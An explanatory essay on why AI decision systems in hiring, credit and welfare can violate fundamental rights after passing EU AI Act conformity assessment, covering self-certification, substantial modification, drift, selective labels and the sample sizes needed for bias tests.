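# Detecting fundamental-rights violations that arise after an AI system has passed its audit

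## What an AI audit certifies and for how long

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated criteria at a given time, carried out by the system's maker or an outsider. Employers, banks and welfare offices use AI systems to sort applications, score borrowers and pick out claimants for investigation. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the makers of such systems will have to check them before sale. A system can pass and still go on to discriminate, invade privacy or deny people a fair decision, partly because an audit does not cover future behaviour. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) treats the first draft of the Act as a plan for Europe-wide AI auditing and defines auditing as an assessment of an entity's "present or past behaviour".

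Suppose a software company checks its tool for ranking job applications in January 2028 and finds no problems, and a retail chain starts using it. By June, the tool has begun to put applicants over fifty near the bottom of the list, where no recruiter looks. This could go unnoticed. The software company tested the tool on the data it had in January and may see little of how the retailer uses the rankings. The retailer sees a shortlist of plausible candidates. A rejected 56-year-old gets a polite email, much like those from other employers, and cannot tell how the thirty-year-olds fared. The public authority that polices such products has received no complaints, so it has no reason to investigate.

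The AI Act names each of these parties, and the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the terms. The software company is the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A welfare office that commissions a tool for itself can be both. The authority is the market surveillance authority, a national body that already does the same job for other products. The applicant, whose rights are at stake, has no comparable role in the check.

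### Why a violation is a legal judgement

In EU law, fundamental rights are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. When software helps make decisions about people, the rights that matter most are non-discrimination (on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age), respect for private life, the protection of personal data, and an effective remedy before a court. Other countries protect comparable rights through constitutions, treaties and civil rights statutes. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. For private employers, these rights mostly apply through more specific legislation, such as the EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment.

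The June rankings alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination in the way that examining a car can establish that its brakes failed. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 12% of those over fifty. This disparity, a measured difference between groups, is evidence, but whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on whether the two groups were comparable, whether the retailer had a legitimate aim, and whether ranking people in this way was an appropriate and necessary means to it. Under the 2000 directive, member states may permit even openly age-based treatment if the justification is good enough. A violation can also occur when the tool does exactly what its designers intended, because the intended behavior may itself be unlawful.

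A US court allowed an age-discrimination claim over the screening software of the US firm Workday to go forward on behalf of a group of applicants, but it did not decide whether the software was biased. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) confuses the two when it describes the software as "conditionally certified to have had a disparate impact". Bias is also hard to establish in practice. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant suffered an unfair disadvantage. The overview gives this as one reason for the law.

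### From requirements to CE mark

The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. This category covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Lawmakers took this procedure from EU product law, where it has long applied to products such as toys and lifts.

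The audit starts from requirements on how a provider builds and documents a system. The provider must run a risk management process, govern its training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers adequate information, design for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements address fundamental rights mostly through the rules on data, which oblige providers to look for biases that could harm those rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but kept this duty. Meeting the requirements does not establish that the system's decisions about people are lawful, so a provider could meet all of them in January and still have a system that violates fundamental rights in June.

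Since the requirements are general, European standards organisations are turning them into technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission has requested and accepted) is legally presumed to comply with the requirements. Berendt and colleagues criticise existing standards for often referring to rights such as non-discrimination only indirectly and for concentrating on one-time checks before deployment. If this criticism is right, the presumption is weakest on whether the deployed system discriminated against the rejected applicant.

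The assessment then follows one of two routes. Under internal control, the provider does the work alone. The whole procedure takes up less than a page in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Under the other route, a notified body, an outside certifier that a member state has designated, assesses the quality system and the documentation and issues a certificate.

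Under both routes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance, and then affixes the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark without a number is based only on the provider's own assessment.

The route a provider must take depends on how the AI system will be used. The table lists the rules in the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, with the 2026 amendments, and adds the longest time a certificate can remain valid.

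| High-risk use | Who carries out the assessment | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider | No certificate |
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | Four years |
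| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body; under some product laws the manufacturer, if it has applied harmonised standards for all the requirements | Five years |

So for almost every use in which a machine helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, "certified" means that the seller has declared its own product compliant. Biometrics is the one exception on the Annex III list, and even there a provider can avoid the outsider by following the standards, once standards exist. (Where the police or the immigration authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

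A recital to the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers come from product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. Berendt and colleagues object that self-certification is at odds with independent oversight, and that the self-assessed uses are the ones most sensitive for fundamental rights. The second point is hard to dispute given the table. However, two of the nine people who wrote the paper work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from compulsory outside audits. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other Annex III uses by delegated act, without new legislation, if it judges that internal control is not protecting people well enough and that there are enough notified bodies.

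### How long the result lasts

Certificates expire after at most four or five years, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 44*, and a provider can extend one only after a new assessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Notified bodies also periodically audit the provider's quality system, and in 2026 the Parliament and the Council extended those audits to AI in regulated products.

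None of this applies to the hiring tool. Its provider did the assessment itself, so there is no certificate to expire and no certifier to return. The provider must keep its declaration up to date, but the declaration has no end date. Legally, the January assessment holds until the tool is substantially modified.

A change must meet two conditions to fit the definition. First, it must occur after the system goes on the market, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. Second, it must affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the existing customer still uses it. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation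 do not count.

How this works on a hiring tool is the subject of an extended example by Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among other members. A retailer buys a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If nobody anticipated all this, it is probably a substantial modification. But Schnurr goes on to four milder variants, and regards the answer as open in each:

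- The retailer applies the tool, otherwise unchanged, to every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model periodically on the last twelve months of applications, and performance shifts a little between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model underneath the tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes markedly.

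Any one of these could produce the June rankings. Whether it also triggers a new assessment depends heavily on what the provider wrote down in January, so, as Schnurr points out, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw the first assessment. A provider that plans for regular retraining and documents the plan can retrain without a new assessment, as long as the changes stay within what the original risk assessment covered. In a self-assessed system, the provider is the first to decide whether they do.

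It is understandable that lawmakers did not require a full reassessment after every update, since providers might then put off updates, including those that correct a bias. Existing guidance on EU product law already reduces the burden, because a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The harder problem is that the definition requires a change to the AI system. If the tool stays the same but different people start applying, there is no modification, and the January assessment stands.

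Deployers can also trigger the test. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The retailer that turned its applicant screener into a promotion tool would have to carry out the new assessment itself. The original vendor would have to help, as the 2024 Act already required, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. All of this depends on someone in the personnel department realising that the change counts as a substantial modification, and guidance on that has been slow to arrive. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that the Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline.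 These deal only with which systems count as high-risk. In June, Schnurr still listed guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission was preparing.

### When the rules start, and for whom

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the Parliament and the Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time. The requirements and the duty to assess now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

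Many systems will remain outside the Act even then. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (A recital to the original Act equates a significant change, in substance, with a substantial modification.) The 2026 amendments clarified that this rule applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. A vendor that lawfully sold a single copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same model to new customers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. The test for a significant change is also awkward to apply to such a tool, because there is no initial assessment that records which changes the provider foresaw.

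Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A welfare office's fraud-scoring tool is therefore exempt for a few years at most, while a private employer's screening tool can stay exempt indefinitely. The exemption covers only the AI Act's high-risk rules. Equality law and data protection law still apply, so the 56-year-old applicant has the same right not to suffer discrimination whether or not the tool is exempt, but she cannot count on anyone having checked an exempt tool for discrimination.

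People have proposed three main ways to catch violations that arise after an audit. The first relies on the provider, which the EU AI Act requires to monitor its system after sale and report serious incidents. The second has independent auditors return at intervals, as New York City requires with its yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The third relies on the people affected and on fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, which can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

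## How a system that passed its audit comes to violate rights

A hiring tool that passed its audit in January may have treated older applicants fairly then and stopped doing so by June. Or it may have put them at a disadvantage all along without the audit detecting it. A rejected applicant can't tell these cases apart, but they have to be detected in different ways. Repeating the January audit on June's applicants could reveal a bias that has appeared since, but if the audit never compared age groups, repeating it won't reveal an age bias.

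### Harms that begin after the audit

A violation can begin without any change to the software if the people applying change. The tool learned which features of an application were associated with success among past applicants, and the audit confirmed that this worked acceptably on the test data. Suppose a rival chain then closes and its older staff, many with twenty years at one employer, apply to the retailer. The tool learned from younger applicants that several past jobs are a good sign, so it ranks the newcomers low for a reason unrelated to whether they can run a till. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a similar case in a hospital, where a tool sorts emergency patients into high and low priority, and an outbreak of respiratory disease that hits older people hardest brings in patients unlike those in the data it was built on.

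A shift in a small group's scores can seriously harm that group while barely changing the overall figures. Suppose a welfare office uses a tool that scores claimants for fraud risk and flags the highest scores for investigation. Scores in groups A and B are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, and the cut-off, 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, flags 10% of each group. Group B's mean then rises by 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps because more of its members have taken jobs with irregular hours, which raise the score. The cut-off is now 0.98 standard deviations above B's mean, so it flags about 16.3% of B.

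Suppose there are 10,000 claimants, a tenth of them in B. The office used to flag 900 people from A and 100 from B, and now it flags 900 and 163. The overall rate has risen from 10% to about 10.6%, the same effect as a shift of 0.035 standard deviations in everybody's scores. A monitor that tracks only the total would barely register this, yet members of B are now 63% more likely to face an investigation. Whether this is unlawful discrimination depends partly on whether irregular hours are actually associated with fraud. Counting flags by group would reveal the disparity, provided that the office knows who belongs to B and that B is large enough for the count to be reliable.

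Updates by the provider can have a similar effect even when the applicants stay the same. The provider retrains the model and releases the new version after seeing that its average accuracy has improved. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% for nine applicants in ten and falls from 80% to 65% for the rest, the average still goes up, to about 82%. An update can also cause harm through another system that hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's tool scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's tool uses the score to decide how readily to raise the alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its tool, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score no longer corresponds to quite the same risk as when the second vendor validated the alarm, so the alarm may get worse at spotting patients in trouble.

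The deployer can also change the results, most simply by moving the cut-off. If the welfare office loses most of its investigators and flags only the top 1% of group A, the same cut-off catches 2.1% of the shifted group B. B's rate rises from 1.6 times A's to more than twice A's, even though the model and the claimants are the same. Adding a data source can also do harm. If a retailer feeds attendance records into its hiring tool to judge staff for promotion, the tool may push down people whose absences came from a disability or a pregnancy. The retailer has also changed the tool's purpose, and the January test on applicants for shop jobs is poor evidence about who would make a good manager. The provider may not know about any of these changes. In Ferrario's example, the hospital's own engineers alter the triage tool outside the provider's direct oversight.

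Sometimes the staff's habits change. A provider may count on a caseworker to catch the tool's mistakes, and at first she reads every file and overrules one flag in five. But the tool usually turns out to be right, her caseload grows, and she has to write an explanation whenever she disagrees, while she can agree with a click. A year later she overrules one flag in fifty. Of every hundred flags, she now lets through 18 that she would once have stopped, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed since the audit. Updates make this worse, because staff learn from experience when to trust a tool, and Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that nothing guarantees they will relearn this after the tool changes. Deference can also change how the law treats a decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Court of Justice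 held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Finally, a system's decisions can distort the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants and a fraud rate of 5%, but the tool sends investigators to 200 people in the north and 100 in the south. They find ten cases in the north and five in the south. If the provider retrains the tool on detected cases per claimant, the north will appear to have twice as much fraud, and the tool will send even more investigators there the next year. The provider could avoid this loop by training on fraud per investigation, which is 5% in both districts. Such loops are harder to avoid in hiring, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites research showing that a one-time assessment misses bias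 that accumulates through such loops.

### Harms that the audit missed

An audit can compare men with women, and younger with older applicants, and still miss a disparity affecting older women. For example, a tool might shortlist 20% of younger men, 40% of older men, 40% of younger women and 20% of older women. If the four groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 30% for men, women, younger applicants and older applicants. The tool therefore passes both comparisons, even though older women are half as likely as older men to be shortlisted. Real figures are rarely this neat, but similar, less obvious disparities can exist in any combination of characteristics that nobody tests.

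It can be hard to tell whether a harm is new or the tests missed it. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, for example, looked balanced in testing but then showed bias against different groups in a live pilot.

In other cases the system works as its designers intended, but the design itself is unlawful. Suppose a welfare office commissions a tool that searches all claimants' water bills and bank records for signs that they secretly live with a partner. The tool is accurate and makes no more mistakes about one group than another, so it would pass tests of accuracy and bias. A court could still rule that searching everyone's records for this purpose is a disproportionate intrusion into private life. More tests of accuracy and bias would not help, because the problem is what the office decided to do.

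An AI system can violate rights without anyone intending it to. Facchini mentions a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which a system designed only to place advertisements as cheaply as possible showed a job advertisement to fewer women than men. An auditor who checked only whether the system placed advertisements cheaply would have found nothing wrong.

### The same audit, three times in thirteen months

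Facchini tested how long a bias audit's results remain accurate for the model audited, using an imaginary venture capital fund that screens start-ups with a large language model. The model reads a pitch and a founder's profile, then answers whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. The name signals gender and one of six origins. Half the founders attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. The experiment used 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

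Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones. In all, the study made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

Founders from the elite universities received more money in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. In the last round the effect held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini does not call this premium unfair. Education is not a protected characteristic, and investors may have an economic reason to favour elite graduates. The premium suited the study because it was large and widespread enough for a change over time to be distinguishable from noise.

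Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Its pattern of answers to exactly the same prompts had changed. The elite premium had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. A premium for French over white American names, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had vanished. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names rather than the thousands of calls as the sample. Five weeks later the elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

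The successors of the four original models also showed different patterns of bias from their predecessors, most clearly in DeepSeek's case. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. In its successor, the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported progress. Facchini recalls a similar finding from ride-sharing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found the earlier discrimination at that stage, but found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

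Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a purchased model can change under the same name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, such as its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider puts a different model behind the name or withdraws the model. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in a changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

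The study also examined the documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model range from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

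The evidence is limited in several ways. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so the change in gpt-4.1 could be version drift or a silent replacement. Three of the four comparisons with successors span a year, so the new model may not account for all of the difference. One repeat per model is too few to estimate ordinary variation. The gpt-5.6-sol premium halved within five weeks, but it had varied almost as much during a single run. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The experiment also covers only one task, which is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

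Facchini concludes that the bias persists across the whole class of models, while an audit result applies to one model on one date and expires. The evidence for persistence seems to me stronger than the evidence for expiry. An auditor who reported in 2025 that gpt-4.1 favoured elite graduates would still have been right in 2026. Expiry matters more when a pass depends on the size of an effect, as the gender results show most clearly. DeepSeek's 2025 model favoured women by 0.19 standard deviations, just under Facchini's threshold of 0.20 for a small effect. Its successor favoured them by 0.54, an increase that held up under the strict test. A fund that used that threshold would have passed the old model and failed the new one, even though it did not choose the replacement. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period in the study.

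### When an updated system is still the same system

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Recital 128* treats a substantially modified system as "a new AI system" rather than the one the provider assessed. It gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may have this effect. Article 43(4) exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn, but the recital adds the condition that the provider must have assessed those changes as well as documented them.

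If a provider retrains its hiring tool every month, it can describe the retraining in January but cannot yet test the model that June's data will produce. It can assess the retraining procedure and its limits, such as a rule that blocks any update if the shortlisting rates of two age groups differ too much. If the original risk assessment set no limit on differences between groups, the tool could stay within the assessment's limits and still discriminate.

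Providers could make the exemption very wide. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an AI agent for credit decisions that improves itself by rewriting the software around its language model. It can choose only from a fixed set of edits and accepts them according to a fixed rule, so the provider can document all the possible versions before deployment. The paper presents this as a way to meet Article 43(4). It also states that the design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, and that the experiments provide no evidence about bias because the test data contain no protected characteristics. A provider could therefore plan every change without knowing how the changes affect women or older borrowers.

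The US Food and Drug Administration starts from a similar idea for medical software. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, it asks manufacturers for a list of expected changes and a protocol for making them safely, combined with monitoring of real-world performance. They also warn that an update can change how well a system performs for subgroups even if it triggers no new assessment under the AI Act.

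It is less clear what to do about a system that changes gradually. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers an agent whose behaviour shifts as it accumulates memories of past cases, without any retraining. Its provider knew that it would drift but not in which direction. The paper finds that the Commission has not yet addressed whether such a provider counts as having foreseen the change, although Article 96 of the AI Act obliges it to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Small planned updates can also add up, and Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification.

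*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) is much stricter and counts any change to a system's configuration as a substantial modification. This would end the argument over which changes count, but it would treat a minor bug fix like a new model. The paper would also give each claim of conformity a confidence level and an expiry date, neither of which the Act provides.

Ferrario draws on the philosophy of artefacts to propose that a system remains the same over time if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the set of commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and the level is a single measure of how well the system meets them. Ferrario argues that the Act already works much like this. The conformity assessment sets the baseline, monitoring checks the system against it, and a substantial modification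 marks the end of the old system.

In the hospital example, the provider retrains the triage tool overnight for about a month after the outbreak, adds fairness constraints to reduce disparities by age, and introduces a new kind of explanation. Overall accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is the same, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Under Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are right unless the first assessment provided for these changes, because the new constraints and explanations alter the commitments that define the system.

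The criterion fits the Act less closely than Ferrario suggests. As Ferrario acknowledges, the legal definition of a substantial modification does not mention a trustworthiness level, so the argument relies on scattered references to performance elsewhere in the Act. The difference matters when the population changes. The welfare tool that now flags 16.3% of group B has the same code, purpose and commitments as before, but it arguably meets its commitment to fairness less well, so by Ferrario's criterion it may have become a different system. Under the Act it is still the same system because nobody modified it, which leaves the provider's duty to monitor it. The tool also remains the same system under the Act when the caseworker stops overruling it, at least if no one formally changes the rules on human oversight.

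I am also not persuaded by Ferrario's proposal to combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other dimensions into one indicator. Ferrario argues that reacting to every small deviation would set off needless alarms, and that a temporary decline in one dimension could be tolerable if the others stayed high. Suppose a provider scores five dimensions out of 100 and reassesses the system if the average falls below 80. All five start at 90, and then fairness drops to 50. The average is still 82, so the provider does nothing. That tolerance may be sensible for a brief dip in speed or accuracy. But if someone loses a job to discrimination during a temporary dip in fairness, it is still discrimination, and excellent cybersecurity does not make up for it.

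Ferrario's paper lets the designer choose the weights and the rule for combining scores, rather than prescribing an average, but requires the designer to disclose and justify these choices. A provider could therefore set a minimum for fairness that no other score can offset. This would meet the objection, but it would mean giving up the paper's claim that the system's overall trustworthiness matters, rather than each component in isolation.

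Ferrario's argument about copies of a system is stronger. In the hospital example, the provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and the engineers at one hospital have altered their copy. The Act has no explicit test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. If that hospital discovers that the tool wrongly gives older patients low priority, it is unclear whether the finding also applies to the other eleven copies, or whether a clean test of one of those applies to the altered copy.

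## Why these violations are hard to detect

To discover that a triage tool wrongly gives older patients low priority, somebody has to compare how it ranked many patients of different ages and find out how ill they really were. The patients, the hospital and the provider each hold only part of that information, and some of it may not exist.

### What each party can see

The 56-year-old who applied to the retail chain sees only her own rejection, and she may not know that the retailer used a tool. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) talked to 18 members of the public for its report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*. One of them, in Spain, asked how they could know how to complain about a system they didn't know existed.

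EU law gives a rejected job applicant little help in finding out whether she was discriminated against. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Russian national, born in 1961, whom a company had twice turned down for a software developer job without an interview or a reason. The court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, though a national court could treat its refusal to tell her anything as one sign of discrimination. People now have some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but an explanation of one rejection does not show how the AI system treated other applicants.

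A provider can rerun its model on any data it likes, but its customers hold the real applications and know their outcomes. One provider of an AI system for asylum cases told FRA that it keeps training data strictly separate from the system's operation. Its developers therefore cannot check whether the information the system picks out correlates with protected characteristics.

The deployer has the applications, the decisions and sometimes the results, such as how well new staff performed. But it has this data only for its own cases, which may be few, and it may know little about how the provider built the tool. Both companies may lack records of applicants' ethnicity, religion or disabilities.

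Even someone who can see every decision may not be able to tell whether the tool caused a disparity, because often the tool recommends and a person decides. Suppose a retailer's recruiters interview 30% of majority applicants and 27% of minority applicants. The tool may have recommended 40% of the majority and 36% of the minority, and the recruiters may have accepted 75% of its recommendations in each group. Or the tool may have recommended 40% of both groups, and the recruiters may have accepted 75% of its recommendations from the majority and 67.5% from the minority. Only a record of the recommendations would distinguish the two cases. The retailer is responsible to the rejected applicants in both cases, but the provider needs to repair the tool only in the first.

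An expert who helped develop a police tool for spotting false crime reports told FRA that the tool posed very little risk to fundamental rights, because officers' judgements are biased without it too. Existing bias doesn't make a biased decision lawful, but it is a reason to measure how officers decided before the tool was introduced.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can count its approvals as it makes them, but it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. This selective-labels problem also arises in bail decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that courts can observe misconduct before trial only among defendants they release.

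Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender approves 500 from group A, of whom 450 repay, and 300 from group B, of whom 270 repay. The repayment rate is 90% in both groups, so a check of the approved applicants finds nothing wrong. But the lender may still have rejected a larger share of the good borrowers in B, depending on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 600 of A's applicants would have repaid, so the lender approved 75% of the good borrowers in A. If 600 of B's applicants would also have repaid, it approved only 45% of the good borrowers in B. If 360 would have repaid, it approved 75%, the same as in A. The lender's records are identical in both cases. Without further assumptions, they show only that the lender approved between 28% and 100% of the good borrowers in B.

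The gap in approval rates, 50% against 30%, is visible throughout because it doesn't depend on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves approval rates out of its analysis for this reason, and calls it naive to measure other disparities only among accepted people. It instead trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But that model learns from the people the lender accepted, so it may be least reliable for applicants unlike them.

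Liu and colleagues show that reliable estimates are possible if acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. A loan officer who rejects people for something she noticed in the interview but didn't record would break this assumption. Liu and colleagues also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high. A provider could therefore document the "appropriate" accuracy that the AI Act requires without counting the people its system wrongly rejected.

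### How many decisions a test needs

A comparison of approval rates avoids the selective-labels problem, but a deployer may have too few cases to tell a real gap from chance. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases it needs. This version comes from zarathucorp's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator that credits a 2008 textbook by Chow, Shao and Wang:

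n = [pA(1 − pA)/k + pB(1 − pB)] × [(z1 + z2)/(pA − pB)]²

In this formula, n is the number of minority decisions, pA and pB are the approval rates for the majority and the minority, and k is the number of majority decisions for each minority decision. The z values set the tolerance for error, and *Statistical primer* lists the conventional ones. z1 is 1.960 for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and z2 is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's power).

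Suppose a lender approves 30% of majority applicants and 27% of minority applicants, and the minority makes up 5% of all applicants, so k is 19. The first bracket is 0.21/19 + 0.1971, or about 0.208. The second is 2.802/0.03, or 93.4, and its square is about 8,724. Multiplying the first bracket by this square gives about 1,800 decisions on minority applicants, or about 36,000 decisions in total. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month needs about 36 months to make that many. If 100 such lenders pooled their data, they would need about 11 days.

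After a year on its own, the lender would have only a 36% chance of detecting the gap. If the gap were six points instead of three, it would need about eight months, but if the minority made up 1% of applicants, it would need more than 14 years. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes assuming too large an effect as the most common error in planning such comparisons. A lender that expected a six-point gap and stopped after eight months would have only about a 27% chance of detecting an actual gap of three points.

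Pooling also reduces the number of people harmed before anyone notices. With a three-point gap, minority applicants lose about 54 approvals over the 1,815 decisions the test needs for an 80% chance of finding the gap. That is the total loss if the 100 lenders pool their data, but if each waits for its own data, the loss is 54 approvals per lender, or about 5,400 altogether.

These figures assume that the lender knows every applicant's group, that its decisions are independent, and that it tests only once, at the end. A lender that tested every month would need a stricter alarm rule. The figures also assume constant approval rates, which are doubtful over 36 months because the provider might replace the model several times.

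An analyst who pools the data also has to assume that the disparity is the same at every lender. If only ten of the 100 had the three-point gap, perhaps because they had altered their copies of the tool, the pooled gap would be 0.3 points. Detecting it would take about 38 months, slightly longer than detecting the gap at one of the ten alone. Pooling can also produce a gap that no lender has. Suppose one lender approves 50% of both groups and another approves 10% of both. If majority applicants split evenly between them but 60% of minority applicants go to the stricter lender, the pooled approval rates are 30% and 26%. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the groups within each lender and then combining the results.

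Comparing errors rather than approvals takes longer still. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) notes that a test of missed cases depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not the group's total size. An employer that wants to know how often its tool rejects suitable applicants can count only the suitable ones. If one applicant in five is suitable, and the tool shortlists 30% of suitable majority applicants and 27% of suitable minority applicants, the 36-month wait becomes about 15 years.

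Published audits also have to rely on small samples. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares how well a model identifies diabetes patients who will return to hospital, and for two racial groups the comparison rests on 43 and 31 readmissions. In the same study, rerunning the models with different numerical settings changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already too close to call given the sample size, but none of the 43 clear verdicts. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that test sets in research on educational software rarely exceed 2,000 people. It suggests that low statistical power may explain why some studies find bias where similar ones do not, and recommends pooling data across sites.

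*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a retailer shortlists 30% of applicants and rejects all eight who use a wheelchair. This would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so even rejecting every wheelchair user would not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

One established response to unreliable estimates for small groups is to relax the standard for them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a definition by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies a group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and requires the result to stay below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the population could fall almost 20 percentage points behind the overall rate and still pass. This keeps the estimates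 reliable, but it gives the least protection to the people whose treatment is already hardest to check, even though nothing in equality law makes discrimination against a small group more acceptable.

A clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the test examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. Roy and colleagues note that the printed output looks identical in each case. They built synthetic patient data with known biases and tested a method for diagnosing where a disparity came from. The method was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of features, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no warning. Failure rates might be different with real patient data, but the failures would be harder to notice because nobody would know the right answer.

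### From a disparity to a violation

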